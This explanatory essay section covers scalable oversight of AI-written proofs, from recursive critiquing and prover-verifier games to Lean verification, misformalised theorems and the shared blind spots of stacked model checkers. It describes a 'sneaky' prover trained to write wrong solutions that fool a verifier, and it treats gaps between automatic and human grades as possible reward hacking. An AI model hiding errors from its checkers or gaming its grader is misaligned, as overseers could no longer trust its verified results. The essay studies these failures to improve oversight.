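Xueru Wen and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). People answered exam questions, others criticised the answers, and others again criticised the critiques. Accuracy generally rose from one level to the next. Because later judges had more material to work with, the researchers also compared the results with votes among people who had worked on the question directly, and the critiques still tended to be more accurate. The results were much weaker when models played every role. The questions had known answers and took only minutes, so the experiment gives little idea of how many levels a research proof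 would need.

### Training generators to write checkable solutions

The generator can also make checking easier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a generator, which they call the prover, on grade-school word problems. It played two roles against a much smaller verifier:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
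2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. In its "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
4. The verifier retrained on solutions from both roles, and the cycle began again.

The sneaky solutions give the verifier examples of errors it misses. Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the procedure also produces a generator that is good at hiding errors.

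Rewarding only correct answers produced the largest gain in the generator's accuracy, but people found the resulting solutions harder to check. Training for checkable solutions achieved only about half that gain, a difference OpenAI calls a "legibility tax". The game also needs an answer key to determine which role a solution fits.

Later work on proofs makes the tax look less inevitable. Qu and colleagues rewarded their small model according to a seven-point marking scheme for each problem that credits intermediate results and deducts points for gaps. This stage of training raised the model's score on one set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, and its accuracy on problems with a short final answer from 57.5% to 67.5%, although it had not trained on answer-only questions. Qu and colleagues did not train a copy on answers alone for comparison, so some tax could remain.

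An evaluator on their team also compared the models' writing and found the trained model's proofs explicit and easy to follow. The original model often reasoned in circles or simplified without justification, which the evaluator blamed on training for final answers. Nomos-1, a larger model built for proofs, wrote short and sometimes elegant arguments in which mistakes were harder to notice.

DeepSeek's grading instructions have a similar effect, since a proof can't score 1 if it omits details or relies on a cited result without proving it. A generator therefore can't earn that score by citing a paper for the difficult part, whether or not the paper exists. None of these rewards makes the written proof a faithful record of how the model found it.

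### What Lean guarantees

In Lean, people write both a theorem and its proof in a formal language. They usually write the proof as short commands, called tactics, such as "simplify this expression" or "apply that theorem". Lean expands these into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic, the accepted axioms and earlier definitions. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the proof the tactic built. Independent versions of the kernel also exist, so people don't have to rely on just one program to check a proof.

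Errors don't accumulate with length, as they do for a learned evaluator that misjudges 1% of steps. The kernel checks the thousandth inference exactly as it checks the first. But the guarantee covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean. Consider this statement:

`theorem twins (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p + 2`

In words, for every number N there are primes p and q, with p greater than N and q between p and p + 2, inclusive. The author meant to state the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have tried to prove that conjecture for well over a century. But the statement as written is easy to prove by taking any prime p greater than N and letting q equal p. Every inference in that proof is valid, and Lean would accept it.

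The mistake is a single symbol. Changing p ≤ q to p < q requires the two primes to differ, which turns the statement into the real conjecture. Lean can't detect this mistake because someone could reasonably try to prove either version, and only a person knows which one they meant. Definitions can cause similar mistakes. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean.

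Formal proofs are no longer rare. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a system that proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of competition problems with formal statements. It also proved 251 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, another benchmark, on which GPT-5.6's official result is 112. The Lean kernel checked every proof.

Lean's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances as evidence of whether the reasoning is sound. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had a model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, so that Lean's verdicts could serve as training labels for a PRM. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to review a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lean can reject a proof with the right idea because the model applied a formal rule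 in the wrong direction. Lean also can't check whether the prose and the code make the same argument, so a second model had to judge that.

Many fields have no such formal language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) builds software agents from small parts with automatic checks and lists what the checks cannot cover. A program can confirm that an agent called an existing tool with the right type of input, but not that the call does what the user wanted, which is a matter of meaning. Bhat excludes summarising and open-ended writing because their quality depends on judgement. In forecasting, history or policy, a formal language could let a program confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but most disputes are about the premises.

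### Who checks the last checker?

One objection to stacking checkers is that the meta-verifier can also be wrong, so it needs its own checker, which needs another. The usual reply is that each checker answers an easier question than the last, so the stack can stop at a question that people or simple programs answer reliably. Shao and colleagues claim that judging a reported fault is easier than finding one and that models learn to do it from fewer examples, but they don't report a measurement that compares the two tasks.

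Kong and colleagues' results offer some support. As a verifier, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 32.0% of invalid proofs for the right reason. When the same model compared other verifiers' reports with experts' analyses, its judgements matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The second task was clearly easier, but it required an expert analysis, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its grading method, which needs a marking scheme and a reference solution, neither of which exists for new theorems.

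The direct evidence that questions get easier comes mainly from people answering exam questions and from models that could consult an expert's answer. For proofs without a reference, the evidence is indirect and comes from systems built on this idea that have won olympiad medals.

The reply also covers only half of the problem, because stacking checkers helps to remove invented faults but does little about missed ones. The next checker can test a report that line 4 is wrong by examining that line, but to test a report that finds no faults, someone has to read the whole proof again, which is no easier than the original task.

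Developers try to catch missed faults by adding more readings and more models, which works only if the added checks don't miss the same faults. At the 2026 IMO, Nvidia's verifier estimated the system's score at about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models after the contest. The official score was 30, so the error was small, but adding the jury did not correct it. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems, the ones the system failed to solve, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect a "shared blind spot".

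A larger example comes from the 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set aside as a benchmark. Three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol each labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be expected to fail on fewer than one of the 200 proofs, but they all failed on 26. Some of those 26 may be errors in the benchmark, since its labels come from Lean and a model, and no person checked them. Even if half are, the four models share far more mistakes than chance would produce.

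Training could make this worse. Yang and colleagues warn that generators and evaluators that develop together may adapt to each other while their performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

In practice, researchers stop the regress by having people check a sample. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that an automatic proof grader's scores correlate strongly with human scores (r = 0.93) but can be less accurate on machine-written proofs, and it treats a difference between automatic and human scores as a possible sign of reward hacking. Qu and colleagues looked for such differences and found that their evaluator agreed with the automatic grader on most problems. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. These audits work because experienced people can still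 judge olympiad proofs.

Lean can end the regress for proofs that people can't judge if they can still check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. This check takes much less work for the nine-line statement about the zeta function than for the million lines of the Yang–Mills proof.
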